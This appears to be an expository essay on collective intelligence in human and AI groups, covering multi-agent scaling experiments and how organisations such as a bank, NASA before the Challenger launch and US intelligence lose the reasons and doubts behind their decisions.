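### Is there such a thing as a clever group?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a single statistical factor, general intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley and colleagues looked for the same pattern in groups. They put 699 people into groups of two to five and had them solve visual puzzles, brainstorm, make moral judgments together and negotiate over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the rest. In the first of two studies,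 with 40 groups of three, one factor accounted for 43% of the variation in scores, and it predicted how well a group later played checkers against a computer. Across both studies, the factor correlated only weakly with the members' own intelligence, at 0.15 for their average score and 0.19 for the best member's.

Members' sensitivity to one another's feelings, an even share of the talking, and the proportion of women mattered more, according to *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, a review of the field by Cui and Yasseri (2024). On this evidence, a lending panel wastes some of what its members know when the manager does all the talking.

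*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl et al., 2021) pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. It again found a single factor, and the way members worked together predicted that factor better than individual skill did. *The structure of group task performance* (Credé and Howardson, 2017) had already reanalysed earlier data and argued that the factor explained little of the variation on many tasks. It also showed by simulation that a few groups that make no effort can create the appearance of a general factor, because they score badly on everything. A larger sample doesn't by itself remove that problem. *Smart groups of smart people* (Bates and Gupta, 2017) reported new experiments and attributed about 80% of the differences between groups to the members' IQ.

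Even if Woolley and colleagues are right, their factor only compares groups with other groups. A group could rank first and still do worse than its cleverest member would have done alone.

### Better than the person, or better than the machine?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, collected 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In one, people who had to tell real hotel reviews from fake ones were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with help from AI, but the AI alone was right 73% of the time. In another, people identified birds in photographs correctly 81% of the time alone, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%.

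The hotel reviews were more typical. On average, combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell short of the better of the two by 0.23. The losses were mostly in tasks that required a decision. Tasks that involved creating content, such as writing, looked more promising, though few experiments covered them. Adding the AI helped where people were stronger to begin with, but adding people made the result worse where the AI was stronger. One plausible reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI has got it wrong.

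The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, before nearly all the models now in use were released. AI alone now outperforms people at many more tasks, so if the old pattern still holds, there are more decisions on which a person and an AI together do worse than the AI would alone.

Zöller and colleagues reported a more favourable result in a 2025 study, *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*. They combined diagnoses from physicians and language models on 2,133 written cases. The mixed collectives were more accurate than physicians alone or models alone, because when the models missed a diagnosis, a physician had often found it. However, a formula merged their separate lists of diagnoses, and the physicians and models never talked to one another.

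People and machines can lose that advantage when they interact. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, write that people and machines do not automatically complement each other, and that relying on each other can lead them to make the same errors. The baker's loan officer, who formed an opinion after reading the agent's summary, could hardly have corrected for the flood it left out. People's attitudes can also keep a group from benefiting from a machine's strengths. Yasseri and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment in which bots got more cooperation from their partners than humans did, until the partners learned that they were playing with bots.

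### Why extra members get expensive

Each of a group's *n* members can link with *n* − 1 others, and each link joins two members, so the group has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible links. Ten members have 45 and a hundred have 4,950. Doubling a large group roughly quadruples the possible links but only doubles the number of people available to do the work. A hierarchy in which everyone except the head reports to one superior needs only *n* − 1 links.

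In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) measured how much time AI organisations spend on coordination. They trained a language model to act as a chief executive who hires up to eight specialists, all copies of the same model, and gave them shared files and a message board. On long tasks, coordination took 12% of working time with one specialist and 30% with eight. If every link between two agents took 12% of each agent's time, as in the two-member organisation, nine agents who all talked to each other would spend 96% of their time coordinating, and nine in a strict hierarchy would spend 21%. The measured 30% was much closer to the figure for a strict hierarchy, although nobody had told the organisations to adopt a hierarchy. During training, the chief executives in software projects began to hire lead engineers, whose share of all hires rose from about 1% to 11%.

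Denser contact also makes a group settle on an answer sooner, which helps on some problems and hurts on others. Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, review experiments that treat a problem as a landscape whose peaks are good solutions. If the landscape is one smooth hill, closely connected groups do best because everyone quickly copies whoever has climbed highest. If it has many small peaks, copying too early leaves the whole group stuck on a mediocre one, and sparser networks do better because their members keep exploring. Groups that start apart and gradually add links can beat any fixed arrangement. Size and diversity help up to a point, then hurt as more effort goes into coordination or friction. Most of this evidence comes from groups of only people or only AI, and less is known about structures found only in mixed groups, such as a person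 who acts as gatekeeper to a network of agents.

*Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026), a study from NTT Research and Harvard, found another way that adding members can make a group less accurate. Each AI agent sees one-sixteenth of a hidden flag and must name the country from a list of 28. The agents then talk in pairs, each passing on a guess and a one-sentence reason. With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the average share of correct final answers peaked in groups of 16 agents and declined in larger groups of up to 128.

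The kind of failure also changed with group size. Groups of four united behind the wrong country in about three games out of ten. Groups of 128 never did, but they split into rival camps in nearly six games out of ten. Pavlova and Tanaka attribute the change to which pieces of the flag the agents happen to see. If the flag is Yemen's, a piece with black in it rules out Austria, but a red and white piece can look convincingly Austrian. Agents with a piece that seems decisive stick to their answer, and the rest copy whoever they hear. If one piece in five points clearly to the right country and one in fifty points clearly to the wrong one, a group of 16 has a 97% chance of holding at least one piece of the first kind and a 28% chance of holding at least one misleading piece. In a group of 128, the chance of a misleading piece rises to 92%, and neither side can persuade the other.

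This mechanism explains the split better than the fall in accuracy. In Pavlova and Tanaka's mathematical model, accuracy peaks at a medium group size only when the model includes the mix of true and misleading evidence from the actual games. With only about 40 games at each size, the fall in correct agreement from about half of games at 16 agents to about four in ten at 128 could partly be chance. Pavlova and Tanaka also warn against drawing conclusions about AI systems in real use. Still, in line with the medical study, teams that mixed GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.4 did better than teams of either model alone, apparently because the two models made different mistakes.

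### Agent teams against equal effort

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team across nine models and six sets of tasks. Every arrangement had the same tools and computing budget. In financial analysis, teams with a coordinator scored 63% against 35% for a single agent, an improvement of about 81%. In a planning task set in Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than the single agent.

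The reason is in the logs, where a single agent making a wall looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and finished. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, so only the third did anything useful. Their messages also used up budget that the single agent used for the task. In the financial work, by contrast, several agents could search for different information at once, while a single agent had to search for one thing after another and could not search deeply enough.

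Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to make results worse once a single agent succeeded more than 45% of the time. The exact figure comes from models that have since been surpassed, but the reason applies more generally, since a strong agent leaves a team little to add. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, scored 83.7% with one agent and 86.6% with several on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online.

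In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared a hundred agents working separately, as one team, and as ten separate teams of ten whose members shared a forum. They chose 12 long tasks, including proving mathematical results, programming chips and developing software exploits, in which a program could score every attempt and keep the best. The ten small teams beat the hundred separate agents on ten of the 12 tasks. They also beat the single team of a hundred on all four tasks where the researchers tried it.

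Their explanation takes a little statistics. Suppose that scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The best of *N* independent attempts then scores about μ + σ√(2 ln *N*) when *N* is large. The exact bonus for smaller numbers is 1.54σ for ten attempts and 2.51σ for a hundred. On a task that involved classifying the points in a network, a single agent averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, and a team of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The expected results are

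- best of 100 agents: 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8 = 81.7
- best of ten teams: 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5 = 92.1

The small teams lose some of the bonus from repeated attempts, but their higher average more than makes up for it. A single team of a hundred has only one attempt, so it gets no bonus and can win only with a much higher average. But the average fell on all four tasks when the team grew from 64 agents to 100. For nine of the 12 tasks, the formula correctly predicts whether small teams will win, but it does poorly where scores are far from normally distributed.

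In this case, the group outperformed the best of its members' separate efforts at equal cost. One team of ten averaged 79.0 on the network task, while the best of ten separate agents averaged 69.1. The same pattern held on eight of the 12 tasks. The gains were largest where individual agents rarely made progress. On one mathematical proof, the best of a hundred agents scored 19 out of 100, while the best team scored 55.

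But the method needs a reliable scorer. If the bank had ten teams assess the baker, it would still have no program to identify the right assessment. Adding a manager to assign the work made Wang and colleagues' teams worse, whereas the coordinator did well in Kim and colleagues' financial tasks. Perhaps a coordinator helps mainly when the work divides into obvious parts and nobody can check the answer automatically.

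Zarov and colleagues' results are more sobering. With eight specialists, their organisation raised its score on a hard test of mathematical proof from 23.8% to 39.0%, but a single agent that had to write just as much before submitting an answer scored 38.8%. Over 14 tests, eight separate agents whose answers were passed to a selector came within a point of the organisation on average. The organisation did best on professional and research work that it could divide up, and not on programming, while simulated business ventures gave mixed results. It was clearly faster, taking 48 minutes per proof against the single agent's 132.

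### Speed or intelligence?

In October 2026 the futurist Ramez Naam argued that parallel agents generally add much more speed than intelligence. He was answering forecasts in which AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves without limit. One forecast assumes that twice as many researchers, human or artificial, write twice as many papers, and another that doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast. Naam thinks the returns are far lower. Doubling output would take four times as many agents if output grew with the square root of their number, and 1,024 times as many if it grew with their number to the power of 0.1. With logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase in agents adds the same fixed amount, and Naam says the clearest data on large teams suggest returns this low or lower. He admits that there are fewer experiments than he would like.

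Wang and colleagues' formula supports him where agents simply make separate attempts. Going from ten attempts to a hundred adds 0.97 standard deviations to the expected best score, but going from a thousand to ten thousand adds only 0.61. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* makes the related point that forecasts must account for how much research effort people and machines can use at once, as well as the total available.

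*Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, from the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, most of the benefit came from going from one agent to ten. A hundred agents were far ahead after two hours, but groups of ten and thirty caught up when given more time. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that OpenAI's groups of agents lose about as much from getting in each other's way as human teams do. He estimates that a group's effective size is its number of agents raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7, so 10,000 agents would be equivalent to between 100 and about 630 that never got in each other's way.

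The obvious counterexample is the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. In September 2026, OpenAI's mathematicians announced that 10,000 agents had solved it, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. OpenAI reports that the agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models produce. That is roughly 48,000 tokens per message, so the agents spent most of their effort on their own work. Ten thousand agents form about 50 million pairs, so most pairs cannot have exchanged even one direct message.

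Nobody knows whether the proof needed so many agents. According to Understanding AI, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that a thousand might have done nearly as well, and that the company had not run the comparison because of the cost. He gave the multi-agent method less than 10% of the credit and the underlying model the rest. By contrast, a paper from Microsoft Research and Berkeley reports that teams outscored single agents on certain tests, even when the single agents had plenty of time and resources, and that one task was finished only by a team. Understanding AI cautions that the teams' advantage may not hold beyond a few examples.

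Tomašev and colleagues give reasons to expect machine groups to escape some human limits, since software agents exchange messages much faster than people and developers can copy a skilled agent at will. Both advantages are real, and the Navier–Stokes agents used both. Faster messages shorten each exchange, but every agent still has to read what it receives. Copying helps less on problems where a group needs members who make different mistakes, because copies of one model tend to make the same ones.

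Working faster can also lead to greater ability. Understanding AI gives the example of AI research, where agents that finish their experiments sooner make the next model cleverer, though they do not become cleverer themselves. Brown doubts that this will soon make AI research a hundred times faster, but he does not rule out it becoming three times faster.

Wang and colleagues found that, at equal cost, teams of agents running a small model beat GPT-5.6-sol, a much stronger model, on four of eight tasks. This may matter for risk, because someone without access to the strongest models may be able to buy some of those models' ability by running many weaker agents, at least on problems where a program can check how good an answer is.

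## How does communication inside an organisation hide the reasons for its decisions?

A group can use only what its members tell one another, and nobody can pass on everything. People mostly pass on conclusions, and much of the reasoning stays with whoever did it. Social scientists worked out how this happens long before offices used AI agents, and the mechanisms are easiest to see in organisations made up only of people.

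At the baker's bank, for example, the loan officer knew that head office wanted less lending to food businesses, but not why.

### How an estimate loses its doubts

Suppose the policy began with an analyst who looked at 60 loans to bakeries and cafés in one region. Three borrowers had defaulted, which is 5%, compared with the usual 2%. With so few loans, the true rate could plausibly be between 1% and 14%, and two of the three defaults followed a flood. The analyst put this into a six-page memo. The analyst's manager had eleven other memos to condense and wrote that defaults among food businesses would probably reach 5%. The head of risk kept a chart that coloured a sector red if its default rate was 5% or more. The board saw a red square and voted to lend less to food businesses.

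Nobody lied, and each person acted sensibly in the time available, but no director could trace a red square back to a flood. In *Organizations* (1958; second edition 1993), March and Simon call this uncertainty absorption, which means passing on a conclusion without the evidence and doubts behind it. They note that the recipient can hardly check a bare conclusion and has to decide how far to trust the sender. This gives a good deal of influence to the person who first turns evidence into a conclusion. At the bank, the analyst's manager may have shaped lending policy more than some of the directors did, without anyone, including the manager, noticing.

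March and Simon described the mechanism but did not measure it. Graeber, Noy and Roth (2025) measured something very close to it in *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information*, using online experiments with more than 5,000 people. Participants heard a one-minute economic forecast and recorded a voice message to pass it on. Their pay depended on whether their message changed listeners' beliefs as much as the original did, so they had an incentive to relay it faithfully. Some forecasts were for a rise and others for a fall. The researchers also made some sound much more reliable than others by varying such things as the speaker's confidence, credentials and evidence. Other participants then heard either an original forecast or a relayed one.

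Switching from a low forecast to a high one moved listeners' beliefs about what the speaker had predicted by 1.37 standard deviations when they heard the original and by 0.88 after one relay, a loss of about a third. The equivalent shift for reliability fell from 1.18 to 0.12, a loss of about nine-tenths. People who heard an original revised their own expectations about twice as much if it was reliable, while those who heard a relayed version revised them by about the same amount either way. In a later version of the paper, Graeber, Noy and Roth (2026), the loss of reliability is more than twice the loss of the claim across the payment schemes.

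When asked afterwards, the speakers remembered well how reliable the forecast was, and they rated its reliability as important as the forecast itself. They had not thought of it while they were talking. Even when people were paid equally for both kinds of information, about 70% of the information about reliability was lost, compared with 30% of the claim. A line of text on the recording screen reminding people to mention both removed this difference completely.

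The participants were strangers passing on forecasts by voice, so the percentages may not apply to a bank's memos, but the cause probably does. Graeber and colleagues also searched a large collection of everyday British conversations and found that people who ask for information almost never ask how reliable it is.

Something similar happened on a much larger scale in October 2002, when American intelligence agencies completed a secret estimate of Iraq's weapons. John McLaughlin of the CIA later said, in remarks broadcast by PBS, that publishing the short summary at the front without enough caveats was a significant error. He said the full text explained the doubts much more fully, but apparently not all the estimate's readers had read it. The public version was even blunter. A Senate inquiry found that it had turned carefully qualified judgments into statements of fact, the Los Angeles Times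 reported in *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*. The case doesn't show whether the caveats disappeared because people were in a hurry or because somebody preferred a cleaner text.

### What a summary cannot contain

If the writer of a summary knows about a fact only from a memo, the summary can't be more informative about that fact than the memo, however skilled the writer is. In information theory, the mathematics of communication, this follows from the data-processing inequality. If *X* is the fact, *Y* the memo and *Z* the summary, then *I*(*X*;*Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*;*Y*). The mutual information *I*(*X*;*Y*) measures, in bits, how much reading the memo reduces a reader's uncertainty about the fact, and *I*(*X*;*Z*) measures the same for the summary.

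The proof is short. The information that memo and summary together give about the fact can be split up in two ways:

*I*(*X*;*Y*) + *I*(*X*;*Z*|*Y*) = *I*(*X*;*Z*) + *I*(*X*;*Y*|*Z*)

The second term on the left is zero, because the summary adds nothing for someone who already has the memo. The second term on the right is what the memo adds for someone who already has the summary, which can't be negative. So the first term on the right can't be larger than the first term on the left.

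A summary can be as informative as its source on a particular question if it keeps everything relevant to that question. "Three defaults in 60 loans" gives a reader as much information about the default rate as a list of all 60 outcomes, provided that the loans are alike and independent. It doesn't help a reader who wants to know about floods. The inequality also stops applying if the writer has relevant information that isn't in the source. For example, a manager who had seen figures from another region could write a better guide to food businesses than the analyst's memo. Managers often do have such information, which is one reason organisations employ them.

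Even a message too short to condense becomes less reliable if people pass it on imperfectly. Suppose six people in turn pass on a "yes" or a "no", and each has a 5% chance of reversing it. Two reversals cancel out, so the message arrives wrong only if the number of reversals is odd. After *k* relays, the chance that it is wrong is ½(1 − 0.9^*k*), where 0.9 is 1 minus twice the 5% error. If "yes" and "no" were equally likely, the original message held one bit.

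| Relays | Chance the message is wrong | Bits left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.71 |
| 3 | 14% | 0.43 |
| 6 | 23% | 0.21 |
| 20 | 44% | 0.01 |

When a "yes" is passed from person to person, the last person hears an answer as clear as the original. Nothing in it shows how many people have relayed it, so the last person has no particular reason to doubt it.

### Orders on the way down

Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, studied control loss, the share of a leader's intentions that is lost as orders pass down through an organisation's levels. If each subordinate carries out a fraction α of what their superior intended, the lowest level of an organisation with *n* levels carries out α^(*n*−1) of the leader's original intention, because orders pass down *n* − 1 steps. If α is 0.9, the lowest level of a bank with seven levels carries out 0.9^6, or about 53%, of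 what its leader intended.

Williamson used this to explain why firms do not grow without limit. If every manager supervises ten people, adding a level means ten times as many workers but only nine times as much useful output. The wage bill grows roughly tenfold, so eventually another level costs more than it earns. Removing levels does not necessarily help, because each manager then has more people to supervise. A hundred workers need three levels if each manager has ten subordinates and four if each has five. Suppose managers with ten subordinates get 85% of their intentions across and those with five get 90%. The flatter firm then carries out 72% of what its head wants and the taller one 73%, so reorganising would make little difference.

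Williamson's account of control loss matters for composite systems because the loss does not require disobedience. He argued that it would occur even if subordinates shared their superiors' aims exactly, because information passed up the hierarchy and instructions passed down it both deteriorate on the way. Conflicting aims would make the loss worse.

His evidence came from the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people retell passages or redraw pictures in a chain. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) describes how a drawing of an owl became a recognisable cat after eighteen copies. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings, and opinions sometimes turned into their opposites, yet the people in the chain were satisfied that they had passed on everything important. Later experiments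 of the same kind confirm that longer chains produce more errors.

Bartlett's experiments show that messages decay, but they do not give a value for α. The 0.9 above is an illustration, and the true figure must depend on the order. "Lend no more than two million to food businesses this year" will probably survive seven levels, but "Be careful with food businesses, since we have seen a few defaults, though they may be due to a flood" probably won't. So a board can reduce control loss by giving orders as bare targets, but this increases opacity, because the people who carry them out will know even less about the reasons.

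Marris and Mueller disputed the model, arguing that errors add up along the chain instead of multiplying, and that good monitoring would let a firm grow indefinitely without becoming less efficient. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this because no amount of monitoring can make a copy more faithful than its original. They go further than Williamson by simulating how the quality of communication changes over time. They conclude that every organisation, hierarchical or not, ultimately becomes uncontrollable even if nothing around it changes, meaning that the person in charge lacks the information to diagnose what is wrong and therefore can't fix it. This would make opacity and loss of control a single condition, but the result depends on the simulation's assumptions, and "ultimately" could mean next year or in five centuries. Very old organisations don't clearly disprove it, since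 some may have lasted without anyone at the top controlling them.

### Officials with interests of their own

People in an organisation may also distort information deliberately. Gordon Tullock, an economist and former American diplomat, argued in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965) that officials who want promotion have reason to report what their superiors will be glad to hear, because they depend on those superiors' good opinion. Anthony Downs developed the idea in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967). In his account, officials exaggerate information that reflects well on them, play down the rest, and carry out orders more eagerly when the orders suit them. According to his law of diminishing control, the larger an organisation grows, the less control those at the top have over its actions.

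Small exaggerations multiply too. If five levels each inflate a sales forecast by a tenth, a forecast of 100 reaches the top as 161. An experienced chief executive may know this and divide by 1.61, but will then read an honest department's forecast of 100 as 62. That department soon learns to inflate its figures like everyone else.

Tullock and Downs reasoned from assumptions about motives, which they supported with observations of real bureaucracies. They did not measure how much each level distorts information. Their mechanism requires members who put their own interests first, so it lends less support than uncertainty absorption or control loss to the argument that a composite system can go wrong when all its components behave well.

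### Words that only insiders understand

People who work together develop a shorthand, or code. Kenneth Arrow, in *The Limits of Organization* (1974), treated this code as an investment, because staff spend time learning it and can't recover that time if they change to another. An organisation therefore tends to keep a code that suited the circumstances of its early years. Jacques Crémer, Luis Garicano and Andrea Prat modelled such codes mathematically in *Language and the Theory of the Firm* (2007). In their model, one member sees an event and describes it with one of a limited number of words. Another member then has to work out what happened, which takes longer if the word covers many possible events. The most efficient code has precise words for common events and vague words for rare ones.

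Suppose the bank's forms allow three codes for the cause of a late payment, and there are four possible causes. In the city branches, 60% of late payments come from a slow season, 30% from customers who paid the borrower late, 5% from illness and 5% from floods. The best set of codes for these branches is "slow season", "late customers" and "other", which identifies the exact cause 90% of the time. In the farm-lending unit, floods cause 60% of late payments, slow seasons 30%, and illness and late customers 5% each. The best set for that unit is "floods", "slow season" and "other", which also identifies the exact cause 90% of the time. If both units handled equally many cases and had to share one set, the best set would group illness with late customers and identify the exact cause only 77.5% of the time.

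Each unit therefore does better with its own code, as long as files stay within the unit. The city branch has no code for floods, so it records the baker's late payment after the flood as "other". The farm unit does have one, so a reader there would conclude that there had been no flood.

The early signs of an unfamiliar failure are rare events, so an efficient code will tend to group them under a vague word such as "other". This follows from the model, but how much it matters in real firms depends on how often people ask what "other" refers to.

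### Structural secrecy and the *Challenger* launch

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F. It was 36°F at lift-off, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

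The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* found that the people who took the final decision to launch did not know that engineers had advised against it, or that the engineers still objected after their own managers had overruled them. Approval passed up through four levels, from the contractors, who certified their parts, to a review chaired by a NASA associate administrator. After an O-ring problem in 1985, NASA had formally barred further launches unless someone waived the restriction, and the booster project's manager had waived it six times in a row. Officials at the top two levels did not know about the restriction, the reason for it or the waivers. The paperwork from the readiness reviews was several inches thick but did not mention the O-ring problems.

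In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan summarises a study that drew on more than 200,000 documents from NASA and its contractors. She attributes the silence to what she calls structural secrecy, rather than to a cover-up. Structural secrecy is the way an organisation's structure prevents people from knowing and understanding what goes on in other parts of it. Departments can't see one another's work, and specialised language can conceal as much as it reveals. When rules send every document to everybody, people get more paper than they can read, so they rely on summaries.

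The shuttle had 60 million parts. NASA had aggressive reviewers whose only job was to find flaws, but they had to work from the analysis that each engineering group presented. The group in charge of the boosters had seen damage to the joints on several flights, though most flights showed none. Each time damage appeared, the engineers found a local cause, fixed it and calculated that the risk was acceptable. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance, because each decision slightly widened what the group regarded as normal. The group passed its conclusion up the hierarchy under the official label "Acceptable Risk".

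Working engineers and managers at NASA ended up with very different estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle. Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, says the engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 and management at 1 in 100,000. Feynman noted that by management's figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

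People can fail to convey important information even when they talk directly, as happened on the evening before the Challenger launch. After a first telephone conference, one NASA manager thought that Thiokol was recommending a delay. A colleague on the same call thought the company was only raising questions, and he decided not to inform the next level up. The main conference joined 34 people at three sites, without video. Thiokol's managers muted the line to talk privately, reversed their engineers' recommendation, and came back in favour of launching. According to Vaughan, nobody at the other two sites knew that the engineers still objected, and the engineers did not know that people there had expected them to stop the launch. One participant feared a disaster but said nothing, because by NASA's norms it was not that person's place to speak.

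The engineers had the data to prove their case but thought they lacked it, and nobody in the group had plotted temperature against damage for all the earlier launches. After the accident, two investigators who were not engineers drew that chart and found that damage was clearly associated with cold weather.

In its *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986), the US House Committee on Science and Technology concluded that the underlying problem was years of poor technical decisions rather than poor communication. It wrote that information about the faulty joints had reached all levels of shuttle management, including through a detailed briefing at headquarters, but that the people who were told did not act. The committee also thought that one manager may have broken the rules by not reporting the conference, whereas Vaughan found that the managers had followed them. The Rogers Commission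 found that as the joint problems grew worse, NASA played them down in briefings, which is closer to Tullock's explanation than to Vaughan's.

Some of the disagreement disappears if we separate what managers knew about the joints from what they knew about the cold. Headquarters had heard that the joints had problems, but the people who approved this launch had not heard that the engineers expected the cold to make those problems much worse by morning. The committee itself complained that NASA circulated too much information and did too little to show what was important, which fits Vaughan's account quite well. But it also shows a weakness in the concept of structural secrecy. If both too little information and too much count, it is hard to think of a bad decision in a large organisation that would not be an example. Vaughan's evidence about NASA is unusually rich, but it comes from one case,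 which people studied because it ended in disaster, and much the same reviews had preceded two dozen successful launches.

### Decisions that rest on earlier decisions

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann considered all of this normal in organisations. In *Organization and Decision*, published in German in 2000, he argued that an organisation consists of decisions, not people. People belong to its surroundings, and their thoughts become part of the organisation only when somebody communicates them. Each decision serves as a premise for later ones, which use its result without revisiting the doubts behind it. Luhmann therefore put uncertainty absorption, a concept he took from March and Simon, at the centre of his theory.

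The bank's board decided to lend less to food businesses. Head office turned that into a target, the loan officer applied the target to the baker, and the manager signed. None of them asked again whether food businesses were riskier. The bank then makes fewer loans to bakeries, so next year's analyst has even fewer than 60 to study and less chance of finding out that the first estimate was wrong. The lower target also becomes the starting point for next year's budget.

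The estimate of Iraq's weapons contains a similar chain. The agencies judged that Iraq had begun producing chemical weapons again and had stockpiled as much as 500 tonnes of them. That judgment depended largely on an earlier judgment that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons around in the spring of 2002. The earlier judgment depended largely on the presence of a particular type of tanker truck, which analysts regarded as a possible sign of such activity. The final judgment left out the "possible" and the "might", so its readers could not have known how much it depended on the presence of a type of truck.

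On Luhmann's view, the baker's question may have no better answer than a list of earlier decisions. The bank never had a complete reason that someone could now look up, since no person or document ever brought together the flood, the red square and the baker's accounts. (The discursive dilemma leads to a similar result by another route, because a majority can reach a verdict for which no single member has the reasons.)

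Luhmann's theory is hard to test. Organisations sometimes reopen old decisions, as when a bank reviews a policy or a court hears an appeal. Luhmann could reply that reopening a question is another decision, which takes other things for granted. That is true, but then hardly any observation could count against the theory. It is more useful for describing where reasons get lost than for predicting how often they do.

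### Could an organisation do without filtering?

An organisation can't pass all its information to the people who make its decisions, because they wouldn't have time to absorb it. Suppose the bank's analysts produce 2,000 memos a year and each takes an hour to read. A director who read them all would spend a full working year on it and have no time left to decide anything. If each memo were cut to a line that takes 20 seconds to read, the director could get through them in about 11 hours. Jay Galbraith's *Organization Design* derives the forms that organisations take from this kind of limit on what people can absorb. Uncertain work produces more information that someone has to deal with. An organisation can reduce the amount it needs to handle, for example by giving a unit everything it requires to work alone, or it can increase the amount it is able to handle, for example by letting departments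 deal with one another directly. With either method, the people at the top don't have to know most of what happens below them.

This objection is correct, and it rules out sending more information upwards as a remedy, which NASA tried. But an organisation need not lose its reasons for good, because it can still have on file what its board does not know. The data-processing inequality limits what the red square contains, not what the archive contains. If the bank keeps the analyst's memo, an auditor can trace the red square back to the three defaults and the flood in an afternoon, so the decision is not opaque in the sense of being untraceable.

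An auditor can't learn from a record what was left out of it, as the O-ring problems were left out of the readiness papers. Even when the information is on file, someone has to think of the right question. On the night before the Challenger launch, NASA's files contained both the temperatures and the damage reports.

Asking people to state their doubts takes less effort. In the experiments by Graeber and colleagues, an on-screen reminder was enough to stop information about a claim's reliability from being lost faster than the claim itself. The bank could do the same by making its staff write the number of cases and the plausible range beside every figure, so the board would see "5%, from three defaults in 60 loans, possibly 1% to 14%". That might well have changed the vote. Nobody knows whether this would still work after a few years, once staff had got used to adding these details.

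Organisations can also use more than one channel. Downs suggested that leaders consult several sources with different biases, or bypass the middle levels and ask someone at the bottom. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* uses Williamson's model to test related ideas, including a second chain of command alongside the first, in simulated organisations of three to eleven levels. In the relay example, one chain of six people gets the message wrong 23% of the time. If three separate chains carry the same message and the receiver goes with the majority, the error rate falls to 14%, and with five chains to 9%. A single call to someone who heard the message first-hand, with the same 5% chance of a mistake, is more reliable than any of these.

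But the chains have to be separate from the start. If they all begin with the same person, adding more chains cannot reduce the error below that person's 5%. NASA had readiness reviews as well as internal and external safety panels, but they all relied on one group of engineers for analysis of the boosters.

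## What changes when some members are machines?

A bank staffed only by people could also have failed to pass on the analyst's doubts and the news of the baker's flood. But if a clerk had left the flood out of the summary, colleagues could have guessed why, because they know how people skim a long file. In the baker's bank, an AI agent left it out, and its makers could inspect every number in the model and still not know why.

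### Opaque models inside opaque organisations

In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell gave three reasons why an algorithm may be opaque. Its owner may keep it secret, or the people it affects may lack the technical skill to read it. If it uses machine learning, even experts may not understand how it works, because a program that has adjusted millions of numbers to fit its data need not follow steps that a person would recognise. All three reasons apply to the baker. The bank does not publish its scoring formula, and the baker could not follow the statistics if it did. A court order and an expert witness would solve both problems, but they would not explain the summary, which came from a language model that nobody fully understands.

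The philosopher Paul Humphreys, writing about computer simulations, treated opacity as relative to a person and a time. A process is epistemically opaque to people who do not know everything relevant to whether they should trust its result. It is essentially opaque if their nature makes it impossible for them to know all of this. The scoring formula is opaque to the loan officer today but might not be after a course in statistics. A large language model may be essentially opaque to any unaided person, though better tools could help people learn more about it.

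The organisation around the model is opaque for other reasons, such as missing records and specialised codes. Even if researchers found out exactly why the agent left the flood out of its summary, the bank would still not know how much the omission mattered to the loan officer. With perfect records of who sent what to whom, investigators could trace the refusal back to the summary, but they could not explain why the model had left out the flood. The two kinds of opacity also make each other worse, because only the engineers can examine the model, and they lack the lenders' knowledge of what a flood does to a bakery's accounts.

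The sociologist Elena Esposito, in *Opacity and Complexity of Learning Black Boxes* (2021), explains the opacity of learning algorithms with an idea from the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster. The output of what he called a non-trivial machine depends on both its input and its internal state, and each input can change that state. The same question can therefore get different answers on different days, even though the machine follows fixed rules. An AI agent with a memory fits this description. If several such agents write to one another, each one's state depends on what the others have sent. Ten agents with four possible states each could be in about a million combinations (4^10).

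### Too much to read and too little time

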